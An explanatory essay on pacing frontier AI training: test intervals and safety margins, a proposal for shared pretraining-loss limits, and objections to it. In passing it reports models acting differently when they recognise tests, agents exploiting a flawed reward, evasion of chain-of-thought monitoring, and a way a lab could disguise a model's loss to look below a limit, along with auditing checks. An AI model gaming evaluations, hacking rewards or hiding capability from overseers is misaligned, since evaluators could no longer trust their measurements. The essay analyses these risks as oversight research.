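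### Test intervals and safety margins

A large training run allows something like small steps. Its loss falls gradually, and developers can save checkpoints, test each one and stop if a result worries them. They need to decide beforehand which results would be bad enough to justify stopping. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the safety frameworks in which some developers do this. In these frameworks, developers explain how and when they will test for dangerous abilities and how the results will affect development and release. They also name abilities that would create intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons.

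The same report gives the example of a test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The testers measure how much access to the model raises the success rate.

Developers can gain a margin by also testing for easier abilities. If a model fails at something clearly easier than the dangerous task, it probably can't do the dangerous task either. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, points out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing models partly by such upper limits on risk. It warns that too few tests are still hard enough to provide these limits. Once a model passes every easier test, the developer no longer knows how much margin is left. The post suggests testing models on unsolved problems, but failing to prove a theorem is only indirect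 evidence that a model can't help with a weapon.

The interval between tests also matters. For one ability that Snell and colleagues studied, the first model to show it used 1.9 times as much computation as the model that gave the latest useful forecast. If a developer tested only after every fourfold increase in computation, a test would fall within that 1.9-fold range less than half the time.

A margin also has to last until the developer has noticed the problem and dealt with it:

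margin needed = pace × (time between tests + time to respond)

Suppose a developer measures its margin in pretraining loss, tests every two months and needs four months to build a safeguard. The margin must then cover six months of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted OpenAI's pace before February 2026 at 0.022 a year, which would require a margin of 0.011. The later pace of 0.156 a year would require 0.078. A developer who had set a margin of 0.011 just before the change would have used it up in under four weeks, before the next scheduled test.

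The larger margin would be hard to adopt now. If some danger began at a loss of 0.69, the developer would have to stop at about 0.70 under the old pace and at about 0.77 under the new one. OpenAI already has a model at about 0.76, which is past the new stopping point.

Other measures give a milder result. The 90 percent speed-up that Epoch AI found in the ECI would cut a margin of twelve months to a little over six. In either case, frequent testing means the developer doesn't need to know exactly where the danger lies, but the developer still has to forecast the pace of progress for the next few months. After a corner, the developer can notice the new slope and enlarge the margin, but a large enough jump would cross the whole margin between two tests. And if models behave differently when they recognise a test, a test of their behaviour may show a margin that does not exist.

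### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that the leading developers share a series of limits of this kind, based on loss and other measurements. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the main passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. As an example, Pachocki suggested that developers might have to produce a successor to chain-of-thought monitors before crossing the first limit. These monitors look for misbehaviour in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

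The proposal doesn't depend on forecasting particular abilities. Pachocki thinks developers may not be testing today for the abilities that will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable, and models to become more aware of tests and training. A limit would give researchers time to improve those methods. But the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is only an extrapolation from recent progress and lacks the physical basis that aircraft designers had for staying below the critical Mach number. Something dangerous could appear before models reach it.

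Stopping is at least possible. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders said the company paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage. The leaders' essay named no outside body that had checked this.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four weaknesses of the proposal that Pachocki acknowledged. Companies' losses are hard to compare, loss is only distantly related to the tests developers act on, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and his co-authors think the comparison problem is fairly easy to solve, because an outside body could build one test set for everyone. They also aren't very worried about uncertainty over where to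 set the limit, because they think AI progress should slow down now anyway. Readers who disagree have more reason to want evidence for a particular limit.

### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan replied in December with three objections, the first of which concerns reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), by oaoage, tabulates the figures in Kaplan's reply, which include four OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI.

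| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable by 12 points. The same problem appears with Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

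A limit could also widen this gap. Kaplan argues that companies unable to lower their models' loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and that this may be a more dangerous way to make models stronger. In a small example of this risk, the more capable motorway agents learned to block a slip road, exploiting a flawed reward that weaker agents had not. Larsen and his co-authors think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for further training alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Those systems could then help build even stronger ones despite the limit.

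Kaplan's remaining objection is that a company can change its model's loss through how it trains the model and formats the test. In an extreme case given by Larsen and his co-authors, a model that never wrote the letter Z could be very capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing one, because it gives that letter a probability of zero. It would be harder to spot a model that gave one token in a thousand so little probability that each added 100 to the total loss, which would raise the average loss by 0.1. A model with a loss of 0.70 would then measure 0.80 and seem well short of the limit. Auditors could look for this by reading the training data and algorithms, or by training the model a little further to see whether hidden ability emerged.

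Even honest companies can get different figures from the same quality of prediction. If a model gives a word a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39 when its tokenizer treats the word as one token, but averages 0.69 per token when the tokenizer splits the word in two. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the threshold than they are. Measuring loss per character, as Lourie and colleagues do, removes this difference, but the test material would still differ because Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own code.

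The limit could also produce a sharp transition. Companies would keep discovering better training methods while they waited, as Lorica notes in summarising Anthropic's reply, and could apply them all as soon as the limit was lifted. A very similar backlog probably caused much of the corner in OpenAI's loss in February 2026. Larsen and his co-authors would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods, and point out that developers could raise the limit gradually. They support Pachocki's plan even without these additions, because they think the benefit of the extra time probably outweighs the harm from faster progress afterwards.

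Kaplan would keep loss as a measure, alongside measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan also raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to admit evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators would also monitor how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

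Some of these figures could help a developer set its margin. A company that moves much of its computing power into one large pretraining run, or finds that its research has sped up, has reason, even before the loss curve bends, to expect faster progress. Nobody has yet shown how early a warning such figures would give or how often they would be wrong.
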